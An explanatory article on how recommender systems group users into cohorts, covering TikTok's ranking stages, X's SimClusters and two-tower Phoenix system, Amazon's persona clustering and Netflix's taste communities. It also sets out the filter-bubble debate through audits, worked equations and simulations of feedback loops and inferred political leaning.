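# Audience classification and filter bubbles in recommender systems

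## Recommender systems, cohorts and the filter-bubble dispute

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees on a platform, such as the posts in a Facebook feed, the videos on YouTube's home page or the films on Netflix. Large platforms need one because they hold far more items than anyone could look through. Most platforms choose items based on users' behaviour. They record what each person watches, likes and skips, find other people with similar records, and use those people's responses to predict how that person will respond.

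Since 2011, critics have argued that this sorting closes people off from unfamiliar topics and opposing views, a condition they call the filter bubble. Other researchers reply that people close themselves off and the software adds little. A third group thinks that feeds distort what people see, but in the same direction for everyone.

### One session on a video app

TikTok has no viewing record for new users, so it invites them to pick categories such as pets or travel (TikTok, 2023). Those who decline get a general feed of popular videos. A user's first likes, comments and replays then prompt a first round of personalised recommendations.

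Every batch of videos goes through much the same stages, which barely differ between platforms. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray pieced these stages together in *How Platform Recommenders Work* from company posts, engineers' papers and leaked documents. Automated moderation first removes forbidden material for all users. Retrieval then narrows the remaining videos, possibly millions, to about 500 that this user might want. Retrieval has to be fast, so platforms often use a smaller, less accurate version of the model used in the next step.

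That next step is ranking. For each of the 500 candidates a model estimates how likely the user is to respond in various ways; TikTok's own guide to its system lists liking, sharing, commenting, finishing and skipping among them. A formula combines the estimates into one score, in its simplest form a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = w_1 \Pr(\text{finish}) + w_2 \Pr(\text{like}) + w_3 \Pr(\text{share}) + \dots$$

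The weights given to each predicted action can change the ranking. In an invented example, watching to the end counts 1, a like 5 and a share 10. A cooking video with probabilities of 0.5, 0.04 and 0.01 for these actions scores 0.8. A political rant with probabilities of 0.3, 0.08 and 0.03 scores 1.0, so it ranks higher even though the user is more likely to finish the cooking video. Real formulas have more terms, including penalties for material that looks like low-quality news, so no large platform ranks on engagement alone.

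Scoring each video separately can fill the top of the list with near-copies, so a final step checks the list as a whole. TikTok replaces videos that are too similar to the ones next to them, for instance because they use the same sound. The app then shows the user the resulting list, logs which videos they finish, skip or share, and uses the log to choose the next videos. TikTok gives more weight to strong signs of interest, such as watching a long video to the end, than to weak ones, such as living in the same country as the video's creator.

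These records accumulate quickly. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half of what they see leaves records on more than half a million videos.

YouTube and X both use a person's past behaviour to choose what to recommend. *Tokens are All You Need* (2026) describes models that YouTube has in production, which use the viewer's watch history for both retrieval and ranking. X published the code of its "For You" feed in January 2026. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, that system also gathers candidates first, then predicts each user's reactions from their likes, replies, time spent, profile visits, blocks and mutes.

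Despite the data they use, recommender systems predict individual users' engagement poorly. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The systems are much better at the aggregate task of finding the subset of users among whom a niche item will do well.

### Cohorts, feedback loops and exploration

A recommender predicts a person's response to a post from how similar users responded to similar posts. A cohort is a group of users whom a platform treats alike because they behave similarly. It can be as small as two users. On TikTok, for example, if another user has engaged with two of the videos that you engaged with, the system may predict that you will also engage with a third video that user engaged with.

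A cohort can exist without a name or a list of members. Many systems give each user and each item an embedding, a list of numbers that places it near others with similar behaviour, and a cohort can be a neighbourhood in that space (the next section covers methods for finding such clusters). Age, language and location help with new users but matter less as the behavioural record grows, though a system may still infer them indirectly from that record. Narayanan recalls that Black users of Netflix complained of film thumbnails that showed minor Black characters, as if the company had chosen the images by race. Netflix replied that it does not ask users for their race. Both sides could be right, because viewing history alone contains enough information to approximate a user's race.

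Recommendations influence what people click, and those clicks influence the next recommendations, creating a feedback loop. People can only respond to what a platform shows them, so their tastes can't be inferred directly from their history. For example, a person who watches three videos about knee surgery before an operation may be shown thirty more and finish some of them because they are there. The person's history then shows a strong interest in knee surgery, part of which the system produced.

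Exploration works against the feedback loop by showing users items outside their known interests to learn how they respond. TikTok says in a post that it does this deliberately, to let people stumble on new categories and to find out what is popular with a wider range of audiences. An unfamiliar video is more likely to fail with the user than a familiar one, so platforms have to decide how many to show. The company also concedes in the post that optimising for relevance risks "an increasingly homogenous stream of videos".

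### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and rabbit holes

People often use these terms interchangeably, which muddles the argument, because each makes a different claim.

A filter bubble forms when personalisation narrows what a person sees. The standard example comes from Pariser (2011), in *How the net traps us all in our own little bubbles*. In the spring of 2010, while oil from the Deepwater Horizon rig was pouring into the Gulf of Mexico, Pariser asked two friends, both educated, white, left-leaning women in the American north-east, to search Google for "BP". One friend's first page had links about the spill, while the other's had only a promotional advertisement from BP. The example is vivid but weak evidence, because it involves two people and one query. It shows that their results differed, but not that either woman saw less than she would have seen without personalisation.

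An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly encounter views they already hold, whatever the cause. For example, people who oppose high taxes could find each other and form an online discussion group without a recommender system being involved.

A rabbit hole is a path towards more extreme items. The usual example is a YouTube viewer who starts with ordinary political commentary and is led by successive recommendations to channels that call for a white ethnostate. Ribeiro and colleagues looked for such paths. According to *AutoLike* (2025), they started from a few known radical channels and repeatedly collected related ones through keyword search and YouTube's recommendations. This method can show that a path exists, but not how many viewers follow it or whether they would have reached those channels anyway.

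### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

Personalised news began as a hopeful idea. In *Less Is More*, a chapter of *Being Digital*, Negroponte (1995) imagined a software agent that would read every newswire and newspaper and put together a personal summary, a paper "printed in an edition of one". Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, called it the Daily Me. He did not expect anyone to want it all the time. On a Sunday afternoon, he wrote, readers might prefer a Daily Us, full of things they never knew they were interested in. They would have a knob to turn personalisation up or down, and one control could slide the news from left to right politically.

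The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the phrase as a warning. In *Democracy and the Internet* (2001), he argued that a varied society needs people to come across material they would not have chosen and needs most citizens to share some experiences. Newspapers and evening broadcasts had supplied both, much as a public street does, because their audiences could not control everything they saw.

Sunstein added the mechanism of group polarisation, in which like-minded people tend to adopt more extreme versions of their existing views after talking with one another. This happens because they hear mostly arguments for one side and adjust their positions to stay in good standing with the group. In *Shaking Hands*, a reply in Boston Review, Schudson thought the concern "exaggerated" because common experience also comes from everyday life, which was not shrinking. Jacobs, in *Different Media*, pointed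 out that extremist groups had recruited successfully with old media.

In both Negroponte's and Sunstein's accounts, the reader chooses the filter. Pariser, then board president of the American campaign group MoveOn, argued that control had passed to the platforms. He dated this change to 4 December 2009, when Google began to personalise search for everyone, using 57 signals such as location, browser and past searches. He argued that the resulting bubble differed from a partisan newspaper or channel because each person is alone in it, nobody can see it, and nobody chose to enter it.

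The claim that users do not choose to enter a filter bubble fits today's video feeds better than it fitted Google in 2011. New users of older networks began by choosing whom to follow, whereas *When 'For You' Isn't for You* notes that TikTok begins by drawing inferences from signals such as how long a person watches. The claim that each user is alone in the bubble holds up less well. Recommenders make predictions by pooling data from people with similar records, so a user shares much of any bubble with strangers in the same cohort.

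Pariser predicted that past clicks would determine what people see next, trapping each person in an ever narrower "you-loop". Important but complex or unpleasant subjects, such as homelessness or the prison population, would reach fewer people because users are reluctant to press "Like" on them. The publisher's summary of *The Filter Bubble* (Pariser, 2011) makes a stronger claim about politics, that a liberal on Facebook could expect to see only progressive links. Pariser also predicted that citizens would lose the shared facts on which democracy relies and live in "parallel but separate universes", a line quoted in Nieman Reports' *Links that Bind Us*.

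### How researchers audit a feed

Platforms rarely let outsiders examine their models, so much of the research consists of algorithm audits, which test a system's behaviour from its inputs and outputs. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing Algorithms*, trace the method to older audit studies in the social sciences. In outline, researchers choose a question, design user profiles and sequences of actions to investigate it, collect what the system returns and analyse the differences. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) adds that such audits can independently check whether platforms comply with the European Union's Digital Services Act.

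Audits of feeds come in three main kinds. (The Ada Lovelace Institute, writing for regulators, sorts the methods more finely and counts six, including inspection of the code and surveys of users.)

Some audits use test accounts, often called sock puppets, to imitate users. Researchers can make two accounts behave identically and differ only in, say, the age they declare, so a consistent difference between their feeds must come from the age. But scripted behaviour is a crude imitation of how people use a platform. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues tried to address this by having language models decide what each account would like or follow. They ran 1,120 such accounts on X in the weeks after the American election of November 2024. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier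 test-account findings about TikTok reproduce poorly and hold only for a short time.

Another kind of audit uses the records of real users, who may hand over their own platform or browsing histories, a practice known as data donation. The behaviour is genuine, but auditors cannot fully observe the tastes users already had. If someone's feed is all football, an auditor cannot determine from the record alone whether the user's tastes or the recommender made it so.

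Randomised experiments avoid that problem by randomly assigning real users to different feeds. Half might keep the algorithmic feed while the other half get a chronological feed, which shows only posts from accounts they follow, newest first. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else. Morosini and colleagues consider experiments that the platforms themselves run to be the strongest evidence of cause, but also rare, because the company decides whether to run one. X and Meta have both run them. Researchers without a platform's help have instead used browser tools that change what volunteers see.

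### Three views, and where they part

Critics of audience sorting argue that personalisation narrows what people see over time, because each click leads the system to recommend more similar items and fewer unfamiliar ones. They argue that sorting also confines creators, because once a platform has matched their work to one cohort, it keeps showing it to that cohort.

Sceptics of the filter-bubble idea hold that people mostly narrow what they see themselves, by choosing whom to follow, what to search for and what to click. A recommender may even broaden what they see by suggesting things they would never have looked for.

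Others hold that a feed mainly shifts what all users see in the same direction, for example towards hostile posts or one side in politics. They expect personalisation itself to do little harm to most people, and look for serious damage in a minority of users.

Audits of a single platform, Twitter (now X), have produced evidence for both sides of the dispute. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reviews several. Bandy and Diakopoulos found in 2021 that the algorithmic feed showed more from niche partisan accounts and less from bipartisan sources, which supports the critics. A 2024 audit of the platform's "Who to Follow" suggestions supports the sceptics, since test accounts built more homogeneous networks when they ignored the suggestions. Morosini and colleagues found a general tilt in X's feed, which amplified right-leaning content for left-leaning and right-leaning accounts alike.

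These results do not contradict one another. One concerns the sources in a feed, another the accounts in a network, and the last the political lean of posts. Much of the dispute is like this, and it comes down to four questions:

- What counts as narrowing? A feed can lose topics while it gains sources, and it can look narrow beside a newspaper and broad beside the user's own list of followed accounts. The answer depends on the diversity measure and on the comparison.
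- What does the algorithm add? Critics need the same person to see less with the recommender than without it. Narayanan doubts that the credit can be divided cleanly, because many of the effects emerge from people and software acting on each other.
- Do opinions change? Pariser and Sunstein both feared for what citizens believe and share, and a feed can change a great deal without moving anyone's views.
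- Who gains or loses reach? TikTok says that neither follower count nor past hits enter its recommendations directly, so a creator's audience depends heavily on whom the system picks for each video. Even a feed that leaves every viewer's diet as varied as before can take readers from one group of speakers and give them to another.

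## How platforms sort users into groups and pick content for them

Each user sees only a tiny share of a platform's items, so the platform has no record of how they would respond to the rest. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025) describes how this lack of data makes it hard to model an individual's preferences. Platforms fill the gaps with the records of similar users, but they differ in how they find those users.

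Some platforms run a clustering algorithm that sorts users into numbered groups and lists the members of each. Advertisers target people through related groupings, such as lookalike audiences and browser cohorts. Other platforms give users and items embeddings in a shared space and fetch the items nearest each user, without keeping a list of groups. X has used both methods and documented them in unusual detail.

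### Communities in the follow graph

Twitter (now X) built a system called SimClusters to find groups in its follow graph, the record of who follows whom. X's help page *Communities Recommendations* describes the steps. Software infers these "communities", and users never join them. They are different from the public groups, also called Communities, that users ran until X retired the feature on 30 May 2026. Fewer than 0.4% of users had used that feature, according to Engadget's *X is shutting down its Communities feature* (2026).

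SimClusters treats every account as both a consumer, which follows others, and a producer, which others follow. A matrix $A$ has one row for each consumer and one column for each producer. In the simplest version, an entry is 1 if the consumer follows the producer and 0 otherwise.

The system then measures how much two producers' audiences overlap. It uses cosine similarity, which for columns of ones and zeros works out as:

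$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{followers in common}}{\sqrt{\text{followers of first} \times \text{followers of second}}}$$

Suppose one baker has 100 followers, another has 400, and everyone who follows the first also follows the second. Their similarity is 100/√(100 × 400), or 0.5. Dividing by the follower counts in this way stops very large accounts from counting as similar to everyone. If the first baker's 100 followers all follow a pop star with 50 million followers, the baker and the pop star have a similarity of about 0.001.

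SimClusters links producers whose similarity is high enough. A clustering algorithm then searches the network for groups of producers with similar followers and assigns each producer to at most one group. Engineers set the number of groups in advance. X chose about 145,000 for the 20 million most-followed accounts, an average of roughly 140 accounts per group.

These assignments form a second matrix, $V$, with a row for each producer and a column for each community. Multiplying the two matrices gives every consumer's interests:

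$$U = AV$$

Take a user who follows two cooking accounts and one politics account. With cooking as the first community and politics as the second, the calculation is:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The user's vector is (2, 1), which counts the followed accounts in each community. In the real system, $V$ holds scores for how strongly a producer belongs to a community, and X removes noise from $U$. But the example shows that a user can belong to more than one community, in this case to cooking twice as much as to politics.

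Posts get their vectors from the people who like them. A new post starts with an empty vector, and each like adds the liker's own vector to it. If users with the vectors (2, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 3) like a post, its vector becomes (3, 4). The system can now compare the post with our user, again by cosine similarity:

$$\frac{2\times 3 + 1\times 4}{\sqrt{2^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{3^2+4^2}} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{5}\times 5} \approx 0.89$$

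A value of 1 means the user and post have the same mix of interests, and 0 means they have none in common. A post that only politics followers had liked, with the vector (0, 5), would score 0.45 with the same user, so the first post is the better candidate.

This calculation does not use the post's subject. If a baker writes about farm subsidies and mostly politics followers like the post, it will go to politics followers. In the example, the third liker follows only three accounts, all about politics, and supplies three of the post's four units of politics. A few early likes can therefore change who sees a post next, which matters more on platforms that test new posts on small audiences.

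X acknowledges that placing each producer in a single community is a simplification, because people post about many topics. It therefore calculates a second, richer vector for each producer by comparing the producer's followers with the people interested in each community. The feed uses these vectors to recommend posts similar to those of an account the user has just followed.

In a 2023 engineering post, Twitter said that it updated its 145,000 communities every three weeks. At the time, about half of the For You feed came from accounts the user did not follow. The company found some of those posts by tracing follows and likes between users, but it found more of them using embeddings such as the SimClusters vectors. The communities ranged from a few thousand users, for groups of friends, to hundreds of millions, for news or pop culture. The number of communities is therefore a poor measure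 of how finely the feed separated people. A feed drawn mostly from one group of friends could be very narrow, but belonging to a community of several hundred million hardly distinguishes a user.

### Grouping viewers and shoppers

Netflix grouped its members by the films and series they liked, because members don't follow one another. *A Global Approach to Recommendations*, which the company wrote after expanding to 130 more countries in 2016, describes recommending to each of these communities what is popular within it. One of these communities liked a specific type of anime. Japan had more of its members than any other country, but still fewer than 10% of them.

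Before 2016, Netflix also used location, on the assumption that subscribers in Poland and Brazil would have different tastes. Todd Yellin, the company's vice president of product, told reporters that Netflix was finding such generalisations to be "greater and greater nonsense". Quartz reported in 2017 that Netflix divided its 93 million members into roughly 1,300 "taste communities". If each member had belonged to exactly one, the average community would have had about 70,000 people. The communities linked seemingly unrelated titles, such as *Stranger Things* and *That '70s Show*. More recently, Quartz has written of "thousands" of taste communities among 325 million subscribers.

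Grouping viewers by taste instead of country does not always narrow what they see. An anime fan in a small country has few compatriots with the same taste, so recommendations based on that country alone would favor titles that suit other people. Grouping the fan with similar viewers worldwide brings in more anime, including titles that nobody nearby has watched, though it may also mean fewer recommendations of everything else.

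Netflix still lists "other members with similar tastes and preferences" on its help pages as an input to its recommendations. It says it does not use age, gender or other demographic information to make them, though viewing history can indirectly reveal some of that information.

Amazon, by contrast, builds estimated household facts into its groups. *Efficient Clustering with Quality Guardrails for LLM-based Recommender Systems at Industry Scale* (Wang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender that Amazon tested in June 2025. The recommender starts from a shopping persona, a written description of a customer's tastes based on their past activity. A language model turns the persona into search queries, and a search service finds matching products. A second language model, the Marketing Critic, then removes products that don't suit the persona.

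Amazon wanted to do this for 38 million customers. Running both models separately for each customer would have cost about $1.1 million and taken more than 500 days with the computing capacity available. The company also needed to refresh the recommendations periodically. Its engineers decided to run the models for about one customer in 50 and copy the results to the other 49. They chose whom to copy from as follows:

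1. A small language model converts every persona into an embedding, so that personas with similar meanings lie close together even if they use different words.
2. K-means clustering divides the customers into rough initial clusters. The standard algorithm places a chosen number of centres, assigns each customer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its customers, and repeats. Amazon uses a faster variant that works on small batches of customers.
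3. Within each initial cluster, the program compares every pair of customers. Two customers match if the cosine similarity of their personas is at least 0.77 and their estimated households are identical in the number and gender of adults, the presence of children, and the children's gender and age.
4. The customer with the most matches becomes a representative, and all of those matches join the representative's group. The program repeats this with the remaining customers until everyone has a representative.

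Each customer then inherits the recommendations that the language models produced for the representative.

K-means alone is simpler, but it makes customers within a cluster similar only on average. It could group the parent of a toddler with parents of older children, and the system could then recommend toys that are dangerous for a toddler. In a test on 100,000 personas with a minimum similarity of 0.75, k-means alone left 2.9% of customers below the minimum, while Amazon's method left none. Amazon's method slightly lowered the average similarity, from 0.83 to 0.80, but an optional step that moves each customer to the most similar representative recovered nearly all of that loss.

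The guarantee covers each member's similarity to the representative, but two members of the same group, who receive the same recommendations, can be much less similar to each other. If two customers differ from the representative in opposite directions and each has a similarity of exactly 0.77 to it, their similarity to each other can be as low as 2 × 0.77² − 1, or about 0.19.

How many people share a set of recommendations depends heavily on the settings. In a sample of 5 million customers, a minimum similarity of 0.75 with no household matching gave one representative for every 186 customers. Lowering the minimum to 0.70 gave one for every 998. With household matching, the figures were 51 at 0.75 and 100 at 0.70. Wang and colleagues note that in practice the budget often determines how far a company has to cut the number of representatives. The price of computation therefore partly determines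 how personal a feed is.

In the test on 100,000 personas, about 4% of the groups contained 90% of the customers. Wang and colleagues point out that a company could save still more by dropping the small groups. People with unusual tastes would be dropped first, because their personas resemble few others.

To test whether customers lose anything by inheriting someone else's recommendations, Amazon compared 5,000 representatives with members of their groups. The share of relevant products differed by only 0.7%, which is within the margin of error. However, the Marketing Critic rated the products against a written persona, not by whether customers liked them. Human annotators agreed with 97% of the Critic's approvals, but it missed 40% of the products they considered relevant. The June 2025 experiment on real customers raised revenue and engagement, by amounts that Amazon has not published,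 but it tested the whole recommender. A version without groups was too expensive to run, so nobody knows how much better it would have done.

### Fetching the nearest posts

Two-tower retrieval uses two neural networks, called "towers", instead of group lists. One converts what a platform has recorded about a user into an embedding, and the other does the same for each item, in the same space. Engineers train the two networks together so that users end up closer to items they respond to than to items they ignore.

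Keeping the networks separate makes retrieval fast. In a guide for engineers, Google Cloud recommends calculating the embeddings of all items in advance and storing them in an index. When a user opens the app, the system calculates only the user's embedding and finds the closest items in the index. Comparing the user with each of several million items would take too long, so the system uses an approximate search that occasionally misses a close item.

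The item tower can also place an item that nobody has clicked on yet if it receives features such as the item's text or category. SimClusters could not place a new post because the post's vector stayed empty until its first like.

A single embedding is a poor summary of someone with several unrelated interests. If cooking posts lie in one region and football posts in another, the average of the two may be close to neither. *PinnerSage* (2020) describes how Pinterest's engineers solved this problem by giving each user several embeddings.

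X released the code of a two-tower system on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). The code is in the official repository of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and its readme file, updated on 15 May, describes how the parts fit together (X, 2026). The For You feed has two main sources of posts. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and Phoenix searches posts from all other accounts by the two-tower method. One tower processes the user's features and engagement history, and the other processes the posts. All the embeddings have a length of one, so multiplying them together gives their cosine similarity, the measure SimClusters also used.

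A separate Phoenix model then ranks the posts from both sources by predicted engagement. It scores each post independently of the others, so the scores stay consistent and X can store them for reuse. Like TikTok, X then corrects for repetition, in its case by lowering the scores of posts from authors who appear repeatedly.

The May release included a small working model and a demonstration. In the readme file for *Phoenix*, the example user has liked and spent time on three posts, about American football, basketball and ice hockey. The user tower turns this history into an embedding. The search compares the embedding with about 537,000 sports posts from a six-hour period and returns the closest 200. The ranking model then puts these in order.

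Each entry in the example history contains only the post's ID number, the author's ID number and the user's actions, not the words of the post. So the small model places posts near each other based mainly on who responded to them and to their authors, much as SimClusters did. X has a separate service that analyses the content of posts for purposes such as detecting spam and assigning categories.

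SimClusters has probably gone from the For You feed. In September 2025, X's older repository still listed it as one of the models shared across X's products, along with a set of dense embeddings called TwHIN. The readme for the new system does not list it among the sources of posts. X writes there that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Musk says the feed has been "purely AI" driven since November 2025, according to Social Media Today. SimClusters may still operate in other parts of the site, since the new repository covers only the For You feed. X's help page on the method was still online in June 2026.

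Netflix has moved in a similar direction. In the talk *One model to rule recommendations*, Feng (2025) described a single model that learns from members' viewing histories and passes what it has learned, as embeddings, to many of the company's other recommenders. *GenRec* (2026) goes further and writes out a member's history as text for a language model, which ranks the titles. In live tests, it did better than Netflix's long-standing ranker despite using far fewer input signals.

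Explicit groups still have a use, however. Amazon introduced its groups because language models had made it so expensive to treat each customer separately, and Netflix's engineers also say they will have to manage cost. A company that wants to run a large model for every user may need groups again.

### What changes without fixed groups

Replacing communities with embeddings does not stop a platform from treating similar people alike. The mathematics of the search guarantees it. Let $u$ and $u'$ be the embeddings of two users and $p$ the embedding of any post, all of length one. The two users' similarity scores for that post can differ by at most the distance between the users:

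$$|u\cdot p - u'\cdot p| \le \|u-u'\| = \sqrt{2 - 2\,u\cdot u'}$$

If the two users have a similarity of 0.99, their scores for any post on the platform differ by at most 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the search will tend to retrieve many of the same posts for both. Their final feeds can still differ, because they may follow different accounts and the ranking model uses each person's full recent history.

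Two-tower retrieval has no cutoff for group membership, so a small difference between users makes a small difference to their scores. Under Amazon's method, a customer whose similarity to a representative is 0.77 gets the representative's recommendations, while a customer at 0.76 falls outside the group and gets another set.

Cohorts also change faster in Phoenix than in SimClusters. Twitter recalculated its SimClusters communities every three weeks, and a user's vector depended on the accounts that person followed. Phoenix fetches a user's recent engagement each time it assembles a feed, so an evening of watching boxing clips can give that user new neighbours by the next morning. This difference affects the argument over whether users or platforms narrow what people see. People choose whom to follow, even if the platform makes suggestions, so a system that relies on engagement instead is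 more exposed to the feedback loop. SimClusters was also exposed, since it used likes to place each post.

The most important loss for researchers is having groups they can label. With access to SimClusters, a researcher could see which accounts were in a community, recognise them as cooks or conservative commentators, and count how many of a user's recommended posts came from that community. The small Phoenix model instead represents a user with an embedding of 128 numbers (256, according to the repository's main readme), none of which stands for cooking or conservatism. A researcher with the embeddings could still look up a user's nearest neighbours, or cluster the users and inspect the resulting groups, but X does not publish its users' embeddings.

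Researchers have criticised X's January code release for what it leaves out. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun calls the code "redacted" and says decisions have moved into neural networks that even X's own engineers may not understand. The 2023 release showed how much each kind of response counted in the ranking, with a reply worth far more than a retweet. X left these weights out of the January release, citing security reasons, and also left out the training data. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, objected that X had published the code to run the algorithm but not the model the code needs.

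The May release partly met Lazzaroni's objection. It includes a snapshot of a small model that X trained on the same engagement data as the full system, so a researcher can now give the model two invented user histories and compare the posts it returns. The full model remains private, and the posts supplied for the comparison are all about sport.

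## The view that sorting narrows what people see

Critics' best argument is that the way recommender systems work narrows users' feeds, even if no platform intends it. The systems learn from clicks on items they selected themselves. They fill gaps in one person's record with other people's behaviour, and they pick up traits, such as political leaning, that no engineer entered.

### How a slight preference fills a feed

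A hypothetical user clicks on 60% of the videos an app shows about topic A and 50% of those about topic B. These tastes never change. The app starts by showing equal numbers of videos on the two topics. In each later round, a topic's share of the feed equals its share of the previous round's clicks.

Of the first 100 videos, 50 are about A and get 30 clicks, and 50 are about B and get 25. A has 30 of the 55 clicks, so it gets 55% of the second round. There it collects a still larger share of the clicks, partly because the user prefers it and partly because there is now more of it. If $s_t$ is A's share of the feed in round $t$, then:

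$$s_{t+1} = \frac{0.6\,s_t}{0.6\,s_t + 0.5\,(1-s_t)} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{s_{t+1}}{1-s_{t+1}} = 1.2 \times \frac{s_t}{1-s_t}$$

The odds of A against B grow by a factor of 1.2 every round. After 10 rounds they are 6.2 to 1, and A has 86% of the feed. After 20 rounds they are 38 to 1, and A has 97%.

A feed that mixed the topics in proportion to the user's tastes would be 0.6/1.1, or 55%, topic A. The app exceeds that share because it counts the same preference again in every round. A's lead in clicks comes partly from the extra exposure it got earlier, but the app treats the whole lead as evidence of taste.

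The user gets little in return for losing almost all of topic B. The even split produced 55 clicks per 100 videos, and the feed after 20 rounds produces just under 60.

Exploration reduces this narrowing. Suppose the app reserves 10% of the feed for an even mix of the two topics and fills the other 90% based on clicks. A's share then settles at about 77%. That is still well above 55%, but B keeps nearly a quarter of the feed, and the app loses only about two clicks per 100 videos.

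A platform knows how often it showed each topic, so it can divide clicks by showings, recover the true rates of 60% and 50%, and remove the loop. But ranking by predicted response will still fill the whole list with topic A immediately, because its rate is higher. Topic B appears only if another rule adds variety, and the rules against repetition that TikTok and X describe don't guarantee a topic any share of the feed.

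### What averaging does to a minority

The loop needs only one user. Pooling users creates a separate problem. Suppose a cohort has 100 members, of whom 80 click on A 60% of the time and on B 20% of the time. The other 20 have the reverse tastes. The cohort's average click rates are:

$$A:\; 0.8\times 0.6 + 0.2\times 0.2 = 0.52 \qquad B:\; 0.8\times 0.2 + 0.2\times 0.6 = 0.28$$

If the platform treats everyone in the cohort alike and ranks by these averages, it shows everyone A. The majority could not do better, but the minority clicks on 20% of what it sees when it could click on 60%. Separating the two groups would raise the overall click rate from 52% to 60%, but an engineer who looks only at the averages sees that the cohort likes A almost twice as much as B. Once B disappears from the cohort's feeds, the platform also stops collecting evidence that anyone liked it.

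The 20 users' poor response to A does provide a clue. A system with a long record for each of them would probably move them closer to other users. The danger is greatest for people on whom the platform has little data and for people with unusual combinations of tastes.

Many voters hold a mix of political views, such as wanting both higher taxes and less immigration. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) describes a 2021 simulation of news recommendations in which the recommender was least accurate for users whose views varied from topic to topic. It often gave them news with the same slant on every topic. Users who began with extreme news later received even more extreme news.

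### Political leanings that nobody entered

A platform can sort people by politics without asking about their politics. Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026), in *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, showed how this happens by training a recommender and examining its internal workings. They randomly sampled nearly 40,000 French users who followed politicians on Twitter in 2019 and collected up to 3,200 recent posts from each. About 23.5 million of the posts linked to outside websites. The model's only input was a table of how often each user had linked to each site. It had no information about users' party, age or gender, or about what the linked pages said.

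The model used matrix factorisation, which approximates one very large table $R$ by multiplying two much smaller ones:

$$R \approx P\,Q^{\top}$$

Each row of $P$ describes a user with 12 numbers, and each row of $Q$ does the same for a website. To predict a user's interest in a site, the model multiplies the two sets of numbers pair by pair and adds up the results. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the table as well as possible. Because each user has only 12 numbers, those numbers have to capture whatever best explains who links to what. People on the left and right link to different outlets, so numbers that track politics improve the predictions.

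Faverjon and colleagues had a separate estimate of each user's left-right position, based on which politicians the person followed. Two of the 12 dimensions tracked it closely. The first was higher for users further to the left, and the second for users further to the right. None of the 12 had much to do with age or gender. News outlets that earlier research had classed as left-wing averaged 1.8 standard deviations above the mean on the first dimension. Right-wing outlets averaged 0.8 above it on the second, and "identitarian" outlets 1.2.

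A simplified example shows how such dimensions affect a feed. Three numbers represent left-wing politics, right-wing politics and food. For a user at (2, 0, 1), a left-wing paper at (2, 0, 0) scores 4, a recipe site at (0, 0, 2) scores 2, and a right-wing paper at (0, 2, 0) scores 0. The right-wing paper ranks last even though no engineer decided to keep it from this user.

A platform could try to make its suggestions less political by turning the political numbers down. In the toy version, halving them for both users and sites cuts the left-wing paper's score from 4 to 1, which puts it behind the recipe site. Faverjon and colleagues reduced the two political dimensions of their model in steps, down to zero. With those dimensions at full strength, about 35% of the model's top ten suggestions were sites that the user had actually shared. Removing them lowered that share by between 2 percentage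 points, for users on the right, and 11, for those on the far left.

Deleting users' inferred politics made everyone's recommendations more centrist but less politically varied. Users had been getting a mixture of mainstream outlets and outlets from their own side, and afterward they got mostly mainstream ones. This is a problem for critics who want platforms to delete inferred politics, because the deletion narrowed the feed in a different way.

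The panel members were interested enough in politics to follow several politicians, so their links are probably more partisan than most people's. The model was also much simpler than X's. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, studied the real system from outside. They used a browser plug-in to collect more than 2.5 million "Who to follow" suggestions that X had shown to 682 volunteers in France between January 2023 and May 2024. They then inferred the embedding most likely to have produced these suggestions. Users' positions along one direction in this embedding had a correlation of 0.887 with their left-right positions, compared with 0.56 for the best direction for age and 0.38 for gender.

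That correlation probably makes the result look stronger than it is. The political estimates are based on whom people follow, and X's embedding also uses follows, so the two would agree to some extent anyway. The reconstruction is also rough. Given one account that X had recommended and one that it had not, it ranked the recommended one higher 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the model that Faverjon and colleagues trained used links instead of follows, and it still captured political differences. It seems safe to conclude that sorting by behaviour often sorts people politically. Critics rely mostly on theory and simulation to argue that it also leaves people with a narrower feed than they would otherwise have.

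### Interests that feed on exposure

The user in the first example had fixed tastes. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) asked what happens if showing people an item also changes how much they like it. In their simulation, a user has an interest level for each item. At a level of 0 the user clicks half the time, at +1 about 73%, and at −1 about 27%. A click raises the interest level by a small step, and ignoring the item lowers it by the same step.

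With a step of 0.01, the average change at a level of +1 is 0.01 × (0.73 − 0.27), or about +0.005. At −1 it is about −0.005. At exactly 0 the average change is zero, but chance soon pushes the interest to one side, and it then keeps drifting outwards. Jiang and colleagues call an interest degenerate if it ends up arbitrarily far from where it began. They prove that interest in any item the platform keeps showing is certain to degenerate under a few conditions, mainly that no single step exceeds some limit, very high interest tends to rise further, and very low interest tends to fall further.

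Jiang and colleagues simulated a platform that had 100 items and showed five at a time for 5,000 rounds. The items differed in how much a click changed the user's interest, and for some of them a click lowered it, as when someone tires of a joke. Four of the five recommenders they tested quickly narrowed the feed to the five most strongly self-reinforcing items. The fifth, which picked items at random, did not.

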